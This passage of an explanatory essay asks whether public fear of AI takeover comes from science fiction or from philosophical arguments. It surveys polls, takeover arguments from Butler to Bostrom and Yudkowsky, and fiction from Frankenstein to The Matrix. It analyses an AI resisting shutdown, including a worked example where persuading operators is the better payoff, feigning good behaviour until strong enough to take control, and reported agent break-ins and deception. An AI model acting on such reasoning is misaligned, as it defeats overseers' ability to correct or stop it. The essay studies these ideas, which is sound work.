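# Do public fears about AI risk come from science fiction or from philosophical arguments?

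## What it means for a fear to come from a source

Takeover fear is the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will escape human control and dominate or destroy humanity. Commentators disagree about its source. Some say the public learned it from science fiction, above all from Skynet, the military computer network that starts a nuclear war against humanity in *The Terminator* (1984). Others say it rests on serious reasoning that scientists and philosophers have developed over many decades about what very capable machines would do.

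Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now heads AMI Labs, told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had painted a "science fiction narrative", though he also thought it too simple to dismiss the pessimists entirely, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. By September he was calling predictions of extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green made the charge more rudely, in a remark about "people who saw Terminator too many times" that Drezner quotes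 in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*.

*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) is an early reply to this kind of charge. It points out that many prominent AI researchers accept that the risk is possible, and that the press misdescribes what the risk depends on. It also offers a precedent from physics. Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

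Some people reject the choice between science fiction and philosophy. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks that advocates should stop denying the resemblance to *The Terminator* because, apart from the time travel, Skynet is what people who work on AI risk are worried about. LeCun has named both kinds of source. In Seoul he traced the alarm to science fiction films. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in Paris, four weeks earlier, he traced part of it to effective altruism, an ethical movement that tries to maximise the good that philanthropy does and some of whose members work on threats to humanity's future. A foundation linked to the movement had helped to finance Anthropic, the AI company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. LeCun's two accounts need not conflict, because "comes from" can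 refer to different things. In Seoul he was discussing whether the scenario is credible, and in Paris why certain executives voice it.

### Which fear

People fear AI for largely unrelated reasons. Some expect to lose their jobs to it. Some dislike surveillance, including companies and governments collecting their private data. Others worry about misuse, where people use an AI system against other people and the system does what its users want. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that misuse and carelessness are the real danger, citing an American air strike on a primary school that the military had relied on AI to identify as a target. In a takeover, by contrast, the system acts against everyone's wishes, including its makers'.

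Most polls do not separate these fears. The Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the June 2026 topline, 52% chose "more concerned" (Pew Research Center, 2026). That figure does not measure fear of an AI takeover. The question is about the use of AI in daily life, which hardly covers a machine seizing power. The answers also don't show what people are concerned about, so a translator who expects to lose her clients and a student who expects human extinction would both be counted as "more concerned". Someone who likes chatbots but puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten might answer "more excited".

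A rise in general concern is just as hard to interpret, because it could come entirely from fears about work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also grown since 2024.

Even survey answers about "control" don't reliably indicate fear of an AI takeover. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. A person can want that and still find a Skynet-style takeover absurd. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, lists loss of control with job loss and privacy among the main public concerns, and treats existential risk as a separate, less widely shared concern. To measure fear of a takeover, a survey question has to name the outcome, such as human extinction or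 machines ruling people.

### The candidate sources

Science fiction here means invented stories, in print or on screen, about technologies that do not exist. In *Envisioning AI futures*, an interview study of Hungarian students, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) note that memes, stock photographs and everyday conversation carry the plots of these stories to people who have never seen the films. A joke about Skynet therefore counts as second-hand science fiction.

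A philosophical argument is a set of stated premises that together give a reason to expect danger from advanced machines. One such premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The author need not be a professional philosopher, but a reader must be able to examine each premise separately and say how rejecting it would affect the conclusion.

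Some texts are hard to classify as fiction or argument. In Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, a machine given the task of making paperclips ends up turning all matter on earth into them, including people. Steinberg retells it for Chicago Sun-Times readers in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* The story has an invented plot, but it belongs with the arguments because Bostrom uses it to illustrate a premise about goals, and a critic answers it by attacking that premise.

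The choice between films and philosophy leaves out at least three other sources.

**News and expert warnings.** An expert warning is a public statement of danger by a researcher or laboratory, usually giving a conclusion without the full argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times column reports both statements, along with an objection from Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation. He argues that such numbers look like forecasts by qualified people but depend on assumptions nobody can test, and that "prophecies" would be a better name. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the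 whole story one the AI industry has imposed on the public.

Expert warnings make it harder to say whether a fear comes from science fiction or from philosophical arguments. The expert may well have reached the conclusion through a philosophical argument, but a newspaper reader then sees only the conclusion. Philosophy seems to have played some part in that reader's fear without having persuaded them.

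News can also make people afraid of AI without a film or a philosophical argument. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two American television programmes and in a newspaper article in 2024. Harari said that OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, so it hired a human worker online and pretended to have poor eyesight. A studio audience gasped. Researchers had run a real test of this kind, but Gefter compared the story with their transcripts and calls Harari's version wildly misleading.

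**Personal use.** Chatbots are now common enough to shape opinion directly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about four in ten US adults use them to search for information. A fluent answer may make someone wonder what the next model will do, while a stupid one may make the idea of takeover look silly.

**Real incidents.** In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Los Angeles Times column treats this and similar episodes as the basis of the current alarm, and says that the scenario was once identified chiefly with the Terminator films. People disagree about what the incidents prove. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, while the column blames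 the people who had switched the safeguards off. Nearly everyone hears of such events through the news, so in practice it is hard to tell whether a fear comes from the incident or from the coverage. The two can support different conclusions, though, because a break-in is evidence about machines whether or not a journalist describes it well.

One person's fear can also come from more than one of these sources. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that readers' positions may depend on how strongly *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* affected them, but it also complains that the heads of AI companies have made matters worse with their warnings.

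### Five senses of "come from"

Even once the fear and the sources are defined, "come from" can mean at least five things, and testing each requires different evidence.

| Sense | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where did the idea first appear in history? | Dated texts |
| Route | Through which channel did this person first meet the idea? | The person's recall of first contact |
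| Cause | What makes this person's fear stronger or weaker than it would otherwise be? | Experiments, or panel data (repeated interviews with the same people) |
| Vocabulary | Which images, titles and plots does the person use to express the fear? | Open answers in the person's own words |
| Ground | What reason would justify the fear, if the reason is sound? | Assessment of the argument |

Marta, an invented example, has never seen *The Terminator*, but she knows from jokes that it is about machines rising up. The idea didn't worry her until she read a news report in which a scientist warned that AI could end humanity, and she has been uneasy since. When an interviewer asks why AI worries her, she says it will take people's jobs.

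The **origin** of the idea is the same for Marta as for everyone else. Historians look for the earliest dated text, and a later discovery can always push the date back. They also have to decide which idea they are dating, since a story about rebellious robots and a claim about machines that outthink people are different ideas and may have first appeared at different times. Marta need not have read any of these texts, and we can't learn from the earliest date how she came to be worried.

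Marta's **route** was jokes, so she got the idea from science fiction at second hand. Only Marta can report this, and she may not remember it, because people tend to remember an idea longer than they remember where they got it. A survey that asked whether she had seen *The Terminator* would also miss this route and count her as unexposed. One such person, a student, told Vicsek and Pinter in 2021, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

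The news report **caused** Marta's fear, whereas the jokes left her calm. The effect of the report is the difference between her level of fear after reading it and the level she would have had on the same day without it. Nobody can observe both levels for one person, so experimenters divide many people into groups at random, show the report to one group, and compare the groups' average levels of fear.

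Real studies only approach this ideal. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists writing at Good Authority, asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so any gap between the halves would show the effect of being reminded of science fiction. Researchers can't randomly assign people twenty years of viewing, so to study its effect they had to compare heavy viewers with light ones, who may differ in many other ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 before and after they heard it. Measuring the same audience twice removes many differences between people, but people who go to a talk on AI risk are not a representative sample of the public. Panel data would help show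 whether the films or the worry came first.

A fear can depend on two causes together. Perhaps the report frightened Marta only because the jokes had already given her something to picture, in which case removing either would have left her calm. Studies that compare people with one another also cannot detect an influence that reaches everybody. If the whole population is familiar with Skynet, people who watch more films may be no more afraid than those who watch fewer, even though everyone is more afraid than they would be if The Terminator had never been made.

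Marta's **vocabulary** depends on the question. If asked to imagine the worst, she would probably mention the machines from the jokes, but when asked for her reason, she talks about work. Researchers need open answers to find this out, since a list of options would supply the words for her. They also need to separate imagining from predicting. Vicsek and Pinter asked their students to imagine a bad future regardless of its likelihood, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Someone who answers "the Matrix" when asked to imagine a bad future has chosen a convenient label but hasn't yet made a forecast. Steinberg's imagined scenario and his reasons differ within a single column. He first thought of a sudden nuclear strike started by household gadgets, but the reasons he gives his readers are Bostrom's, which he got by asking Google's chatbot Gemini.

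That leaves the fear's **ground**, which an interview with Marta cannot establish. The reason she gives, job loss, could justify a fear of unemployment but not a fear of takeover. She may have a better reason that she did not mention, which is that a scientist warned of takeover, and trusting a specialist is often sensible. But her trust is then only as well founded as the scientist's argument, which the news report left out. If the premises of that argument are true, the fear of takeover has a philosophical ground that Marta has never heard. If they are false and nothing else supports the warning, she has no good reason for her fear.

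LeCun also said in Seoul that present systems are not clever enough to control people, and that no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually across many fields. These are claims about machines, and their strength does not depend on whether films about Skynet exist.

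## The philosophical arguments for fearing advanced machines

The claims that LeCun rejects are much older than Skynet. Writers have argued since at least 1863 that machines could end up in charge of people, though they have given quite different reasons. Samuel Butler pointed to human dependence on machinery, Alan Turing to machines that think better than people, Norbert Wiener to instructions that fail to capture what people want, and I. J. Good to machines that design better machines. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later developed an argument about goals, which is now the usual philosophical case for fearing a machine takeover.

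### Dependence on machines

In June 1863, Butler sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pseudonym Cellarius. He was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand and not yet a novelist. In the letter, he applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery.

Butler wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had evolved. This did not require machines to want anything, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them best, and these choices act on machines as natural selection acts on animals. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. He saw more and more people spending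 their working lives tending machines, and concluded that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world".

Butler foresaw machines ruling people as people rule horses and dogs. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. But he noticed that this protection might not last. Machines already helped to make other machines, and if they could ever do so without human help, they would no longer depend on people. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun.

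But people can depend on something that doesn't control them. They would starve without wheat and have spent thousands of years tending it, but wheat doesn't make decisions. A society may refuse to smash its looms simply because it is better off with them. A defender of Butler can answer that people who depend on machines couldn't give them up if the machines later started making the decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how machines would come to make the decisions, and steam engines made none. It is also unclear how seriously Butler meant the idea. He reworked it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a preface to the second edition he hinted that the chapters on machines were an example of misused analogy.

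### Machines that think better than people

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. Most of the lecture, given in Manchester, defends the possibility of thinking machines. One objection came from Kurt Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, which seemed to show that any machine must fail on some questions that a mathematician could answer. Turing replied that such a machine has an advantage over mathematicians because it never makes mistakes. He thought mathematicians could not have their ability to find entirely new methods without also making mistakes, so a machine that could make mistakes might be inventive too. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine that learned from experience, and giving it to a schoolmaster with two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain.

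Alan Turing waited until the last paragraph of his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" to assume that thinking machines were possible and ask what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

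Turing did not state the premise that connects these claims, which is that whoever thinks best ends up in charge. This is false among people. In 1952 a British court convicted Turing of gross indecency over a relationship with a man, and he could not prevent it despite his intelligence.

The usual reply is Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. People differ little from each other in intelligence, but the difference between humans and gorillas has made the fate of gorillas depend on humans. One could object that a lone human in a forest doesn't rule over gorillas. Humans dominate other animals because millions of them share what they know and pass it on, and Bostrom agrees that the advantage built up over generations. Turing's remarks about death and conversation are relevant because machines that never die and can teach each other would accumulate knowledge as a society does. This makes his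 conclusion more plausible, but it doesn't explain why people would let the machines act on what they know.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, suggested one way people could lose control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener thought that the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have ended up directing his master. On this account, the master loses control without anyone seizing power, because he keeps asking for advice and taking it.

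### Machines that do what people told them

Wiener's main argument was about purposes. He used a checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel at IBM, to challenge a belief that many people held in 1960. They thought that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and that the makers could therefore always step in and change its course. Samuel's program reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat Samuel.

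Wiener granted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but a fast machine may have finished before anyone understands what it is doing. Similarly, a driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes are good. Wiener also expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time. The danger he described can therefore arise from speed and a badly chosen goal, without superintelligence (a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work).

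One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. It may fill the warehouses with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt the owner before he realises he should have stopped it six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the scoring of the games leaves out national survival, the machine may win on points and destroy the country it serves. He concludes that people should make sure the machine has the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

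In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener compared automation to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. People normally get what they want by watching how things are going and correcting course. If nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished, they have to foresee everything. Wiener didn't think an off switch or other safety device would be enough, though he said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car that had no handle for taking over. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding because the engineer already knows that pumps explode, but such devices are of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised.

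Wiener's literal-minded machine now looks dated. In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a machine with superhuman intelligence would hardly lack the common sense to see what people meant. Chatbots have strengthened her objection, since they can explain why a factory owner doesn't want a warehouse full of unsold bottles. The standard reply is that a machine could understand a wish without acting on it, as a con man understands what his victims want. This reply keeps Wiener's conclusion but changes the argument for it. The designers' difficulty is now getting the machine to act on their purpose, rather than stating that purpose clearly enough for the machine to grasp.

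### The intelligence explosion

Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea to a lecture Good gave in 1959, along with the thought that such machines would need goals friendly to humans.

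Good recommended building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good nearly always leave this sentence out. They also tend to drop the end of his most famous sentence, in which he wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The fear of takeover is the fear that this condition won't hold. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

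He also thought that somebody would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument is about what would happen once the machine exists.

Some of Good's contemporaries thought that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a person, since people are cheaper. Good replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. A more serious problem is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine improves on human designs by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later gain is *r* times the gain before it. After *n* rounds the total gain, for any *r* other than 1, is

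10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the total never reaches 20 points, however long the process runs. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10. If *r* is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and the tenth round alone adds about 24. Good's definition doesn't establish which value of *r* is correct. New designs also need chips, electricity and experiments, and a clever designer cannot get all of these instantly. Believers in the explosion can reply that a process that levels off may still do so far above human ability. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence about how hard the improvements are, which Good's definition doesn't provide.

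Another objection is that the machine might refuse to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) argues that an AI system has reason to worry that a successor's goals would differ from its own. Whether a system tries to improve itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing this risk, and giving a successor the right goals. A system that recognizes the risk before it can deal with it has a reason to hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, and that AI systems might even resist improvement collectively. But engineers could set a machine to work on its successor regardless of what it would choose, so its reluctance would stop an intelligence explosion only if it could also refuse them.

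### Goals and the means to them

Good didn't say what his machine would be trying to do. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued that this hardly matters for many of the goals a machine might have. His example was a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers take special care, he wrote, it will copy itself onto other machines, gather resources without regard for anyone's safety and resist anyone who tries to turn it off.

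*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short presentation of that paper, gives the reasoning. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Suppose such a system prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. It acts as if it gave each possible outcome a score, multiplied the score by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected that any system able to rewrite its own program would remove its inconsistencies and end up close to this ideal.

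Omohundro derived several drives from a chess-playing robot's goal of winning games. The robot would protect this goal, because a future version with a different goal would win fewer games. It would protect itself, because it cannot win while switched off. It would seek more space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal. It would also try to improve itself, and Omohundro thought that engineers who tried to prevent this would only be giving it another problem to solve.

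Omohundro himself listed some exceptions. A machine might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm its own interests, and tell its enemies so as to deter them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and an AI that destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goal can take over. These cases are unusual, so they barely weaken a claim about most goals.

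The appeal to rationality is more vulnerable. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't limit what they are about. An agent that always lets people switch it off can maximise expected utility perfectly if it values obedience above everything else. Rationality alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist being switched off; it must also have a certain kind of goal. Omohundro allowed for this in a later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), where he described drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The remaining dispute is over how hard it is to build in a contradiction that lasts.

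Bostrom, a philosopher, put the argument into its standard form in a 2012 article and a 2014 book on superintelligence. He separated two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His paperclip machine illustrates this. The second, instrumental convergence, is his more general version of Omohundro's drives.

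Some philosophers reject orthogonality because they think a fully rational being would recognise what is truly valuable and care about it. On that view, a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is pointless and stop. Bostrom's answer relies on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all of that skill and lack whatever makes people respond to moral reasons. This seems a good answer, but orthogonality is only the claim that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. It gives no reason to think such a machine is likely, least of all when the machine has learned from human writing and corrections. Showing that it is likely would require a further premise about how machines get their goals.

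### A shutdown example

Simple arithmetic shows how a goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent has one goal, and success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. It achieves the goal with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and probability 0 if people shut it down. When people order it to shut down, it can either comply or resist. If it resists, it loses 0.05 in value through effort or lost work.

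- Complying is worth 0.
- Resisting is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85.

The agent does better by resisting as long as resisting lowers its utility by less than 0.9. This result doesn't depend on the agent fearing death or being hostile to people, and it holds whether the goal is curing malaria or winning at chess.

The conclusion that a machine would resist an order to stop follows only under certain assumptions. The machine must choose whatever has the highest expected value and give no weight to obedience. It must know about the order and have an effective way to resist it. Its goal must extend beyond the moment the order arrives, and its task must be one that nobody else is about to finish. Changing any one of these assumptions can lead the machine to comply instead.

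| What changes | Value of complying | Value of resisting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.85 | Resist |
| Resistance works only one time in twenty | 0 | −0.005 | Comply |
| If the agent stops, another machine succeeds with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Comply |
| Only work finished before the order counts | 0 | −0.05 | Comply |
| The agent counts disobedience as a loss of 1 | 0 | −0.15 | Comply |

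Engineers can try to choose one of the safe rows in the table, which critics may take as good news, but a capable agent may find actions the engineers did not consider. Suppose it counts disobedience as a loss of 1, but can persuade its operators never to give the order, which it counts as a loss of 0.02. It then expects 0.88 without disobeying anyone.

Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown works only if the reward is between 0.85 and 0.9. If the reward is smaller, the agent still resists, and if it is larger, the agent would rather be off than do its job and may misbehave so that somebody presses the switch. To set the reward correctly, the designers would have to know the agent's chance of success on each new task.

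Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested building a machine that is unsure what people want. Such a machine would treat an order to switch off as evidence that its work is doing harm, expect to lose by carrying on, and stop. This works as long as the machine remains unsure and thinks its operators know better. Once it is confident that it knows what they want, it again compares 0 for stopping with 0.85 for carrying on, and carries on.

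*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun, argues that people and animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those instincts, and that machines have no such history. But the agent in the example resists being switched off without any instinct, so the absence of one doesn't make a machine safe. Zador and LeCun are right, though, that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance. Ordinary chess programs play far better than any human but do nothing to stay switched on, because they model only the board. To resist, Omohundro's robot would also have to understand its own situation.

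### From resisting shutdown to taking control

A machine that blocks its off switch hasn't yet taken over anything. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, supplies the next step. An AI that wants resources would see that people don't want it to use theirs. People are then a threat to its goal, and it has a reason to deal with the threat. The complete argument has roughly these premises:

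1. People build a superintelligence.
2. It makes plans to bring about results in the wider world.
3. Those results differ from what people want.
4. Taking control away from people helps to bring them about.
5. The machine is able to take control even if people try to stop it.

If all five premises are true, people should expect to lose control, even if the machine is not conscious and hates no one. Because the argument depends on every premise, moderate doubts about each one make the conclusion much less likely. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at about 0.33. Someone who gives each one 0.5 should put it at about 0.03. Two people can therefore both find every premise plausible and still disagree tenfold about the danger, though these figures cover only this path to takeover.

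Practical critics usually attack the fifth premise. They argue that a machine starts with no army or factories, that it runs on computers belonging to someone else, and that other AI systems could monitor it. LeCun's view that progress will come gradually also supports this objection, because people would meet weak and clumsy attempts before strong ones. Bostrom replies that a clever machine would avoid clumsy attempts and cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour during testing would prove little.

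If good behaviour is no evidence of safety, it is hard to say what observation would count against the fear. This argument is more useful when it leads to a prediction. Less capable systems with the wrong goals should be bad at hiding them, so researchers ought to find some that behave differently when there are signs that nobody is watching.

### The argument for general readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, present the case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, literally everyone will die. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one.

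Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends mostly on the premise that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers run an automatic procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers what the system's goals are.

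In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a liking for sweet food helped them do so in their surroundings. Their descendants inherited that liking rather than a wish to spread their genes, and once they had the technology, they made calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. A system trained to give helpful answers might likewise acquire preferences that match helpfulness during training but diverge from it when new options appear. It could understand exactly what its makers wanted without sharing their preferences. This answers Mitchell's objection better than anything in Wiener, because it doesn't assume that the machine misunderstands human wishes. The book then makes the familiar argument that such a system would seek resources and protect itself, and it illustrates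 the outcome with a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, reviewed the book in 2025 and was not persuaded by its comparison with evolution. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a system in many situations and correct it. He also objected that a system can have imperfect goals without having goals that lead it to kill everyone. For example, an employee who cares a little too much about promotion doesn't share all of the company's goals, but usually doesn't destroy the company.

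Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test a system only while it is too weak to take over, but need it to behave well once it is strong enough. If their corrections fail then, they get no second attempt. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, replied that this argument depends on a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelming ones, which is Good's intelligence explosion, and she thought the book did too little to defend it. In her view, if abilities grow in small steps, each generation is a fair guide to the next, and engineers can learn from the failures of machines that are still too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even slow progress must at some point cross the line between a machine that could not take over and one that could. Small steps would help engineers only if a machine just below that line behaves much like one just above it,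 and a machine that was waiting for its chance would behave differently once it could take over.

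## What the novels and films show, and what they share with the arguments

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is also about a machine that behaves well until it can escape. Nathan, the head of a technology company, brings a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether a robot, Ava, has a mind. Ava seems to fall in love with Caleb, and he arranges her escape. Nathan tells him too late that the real test was whether she could get out, which required her to understand Caleb and use him. Ava kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb locked in the house. She has told Nathan that she hates him, but she has nothing against Caleb and leaves him behind because she no longer needs him.

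The best-known stories about artificial beings differ a good deal in what the beings want and in how much of humanity they threaten. In *Ex Machina*, for example, Ava wants only to leave the house where she is held.

### The plots

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is a living being, not a machine. Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles him from parts of dead bodies, then recoils and runs away. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family, who drive him off when they see him. He tells Victor that he was good until misery made him a fiend, and he kills Victor's brother, friend and bride. Victor also agrees to make him a mate, but destroys her before she is finished because he fears that the pair's descendants might endanger the human species.

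The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes living workers out of artificial flesh. The robots take over human labour, governments arm them, and people stop having children. A scientist secretly makes some of the robots more sensitive because Helena, the manager's wife, pities them. The robots come to despise people as inferior parasites and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. They then can't make any more robots, because Helena has burned the instructions.

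Isaac Asimov was already tired of this plot in 1940. He later wrote that he had decided never to let one of his robots turn stupidly on its creator just to repeat the punishment of Faust. He called the fear of robot revolt the "Frankenstein complex". *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) explains that he introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in response to this fear. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two rules.

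Most of Asimov's plots come from the laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium for hours because a casual order draws it forward and the danger drives it back. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers have weakened the First Law in a few robots. An annoyed physicist tells one of them to get lost, and it hides among 62 others that look the same. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, wants to destroy all 63. She thinks robots are superior to people, resent taking orders from them and obey only because of the First Law. A colleague accuses her of having a Frankenstein complex, but the robot eventually attacks her. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that manage the world economy have begun to make small errors, which cost their human opponents their positions. Calvin concludes that the computers are now in charge, and she welcomes this because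 she thinks they look after humanity better than it could look after itself.

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that the two astronauts who are awake cannot find. They discuss disconnecting him where they think he can't hear, but he reads their lips. He kills one of them outside the ship and turns off the life support of three hibernating colleagues, but the survivor, Bowman, gets back into the ship and removes HAL's memory units one at a time.

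*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is about an American computer that controls the country's nuclear missiles. Its designers have sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until they restore it. Colossus then announces that it will run the world and that people will come to love it. The film ends with its designer, Forbin, answering "Never!"

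Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) is also a defence computer. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. The survivors fight back for decades and are winning when Skynet sends a robot assassin into the past to kill their leader's mother. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to shut it down. Skynet then attacked Russia because it knew that the Russian reply would kill its enemies at home.

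In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war against humans. People darkened the sky during the war to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now keep humans in pods and use their bodies as a source of energy, while a simulated world occupies their minds.

### How often fictional machines are friendly

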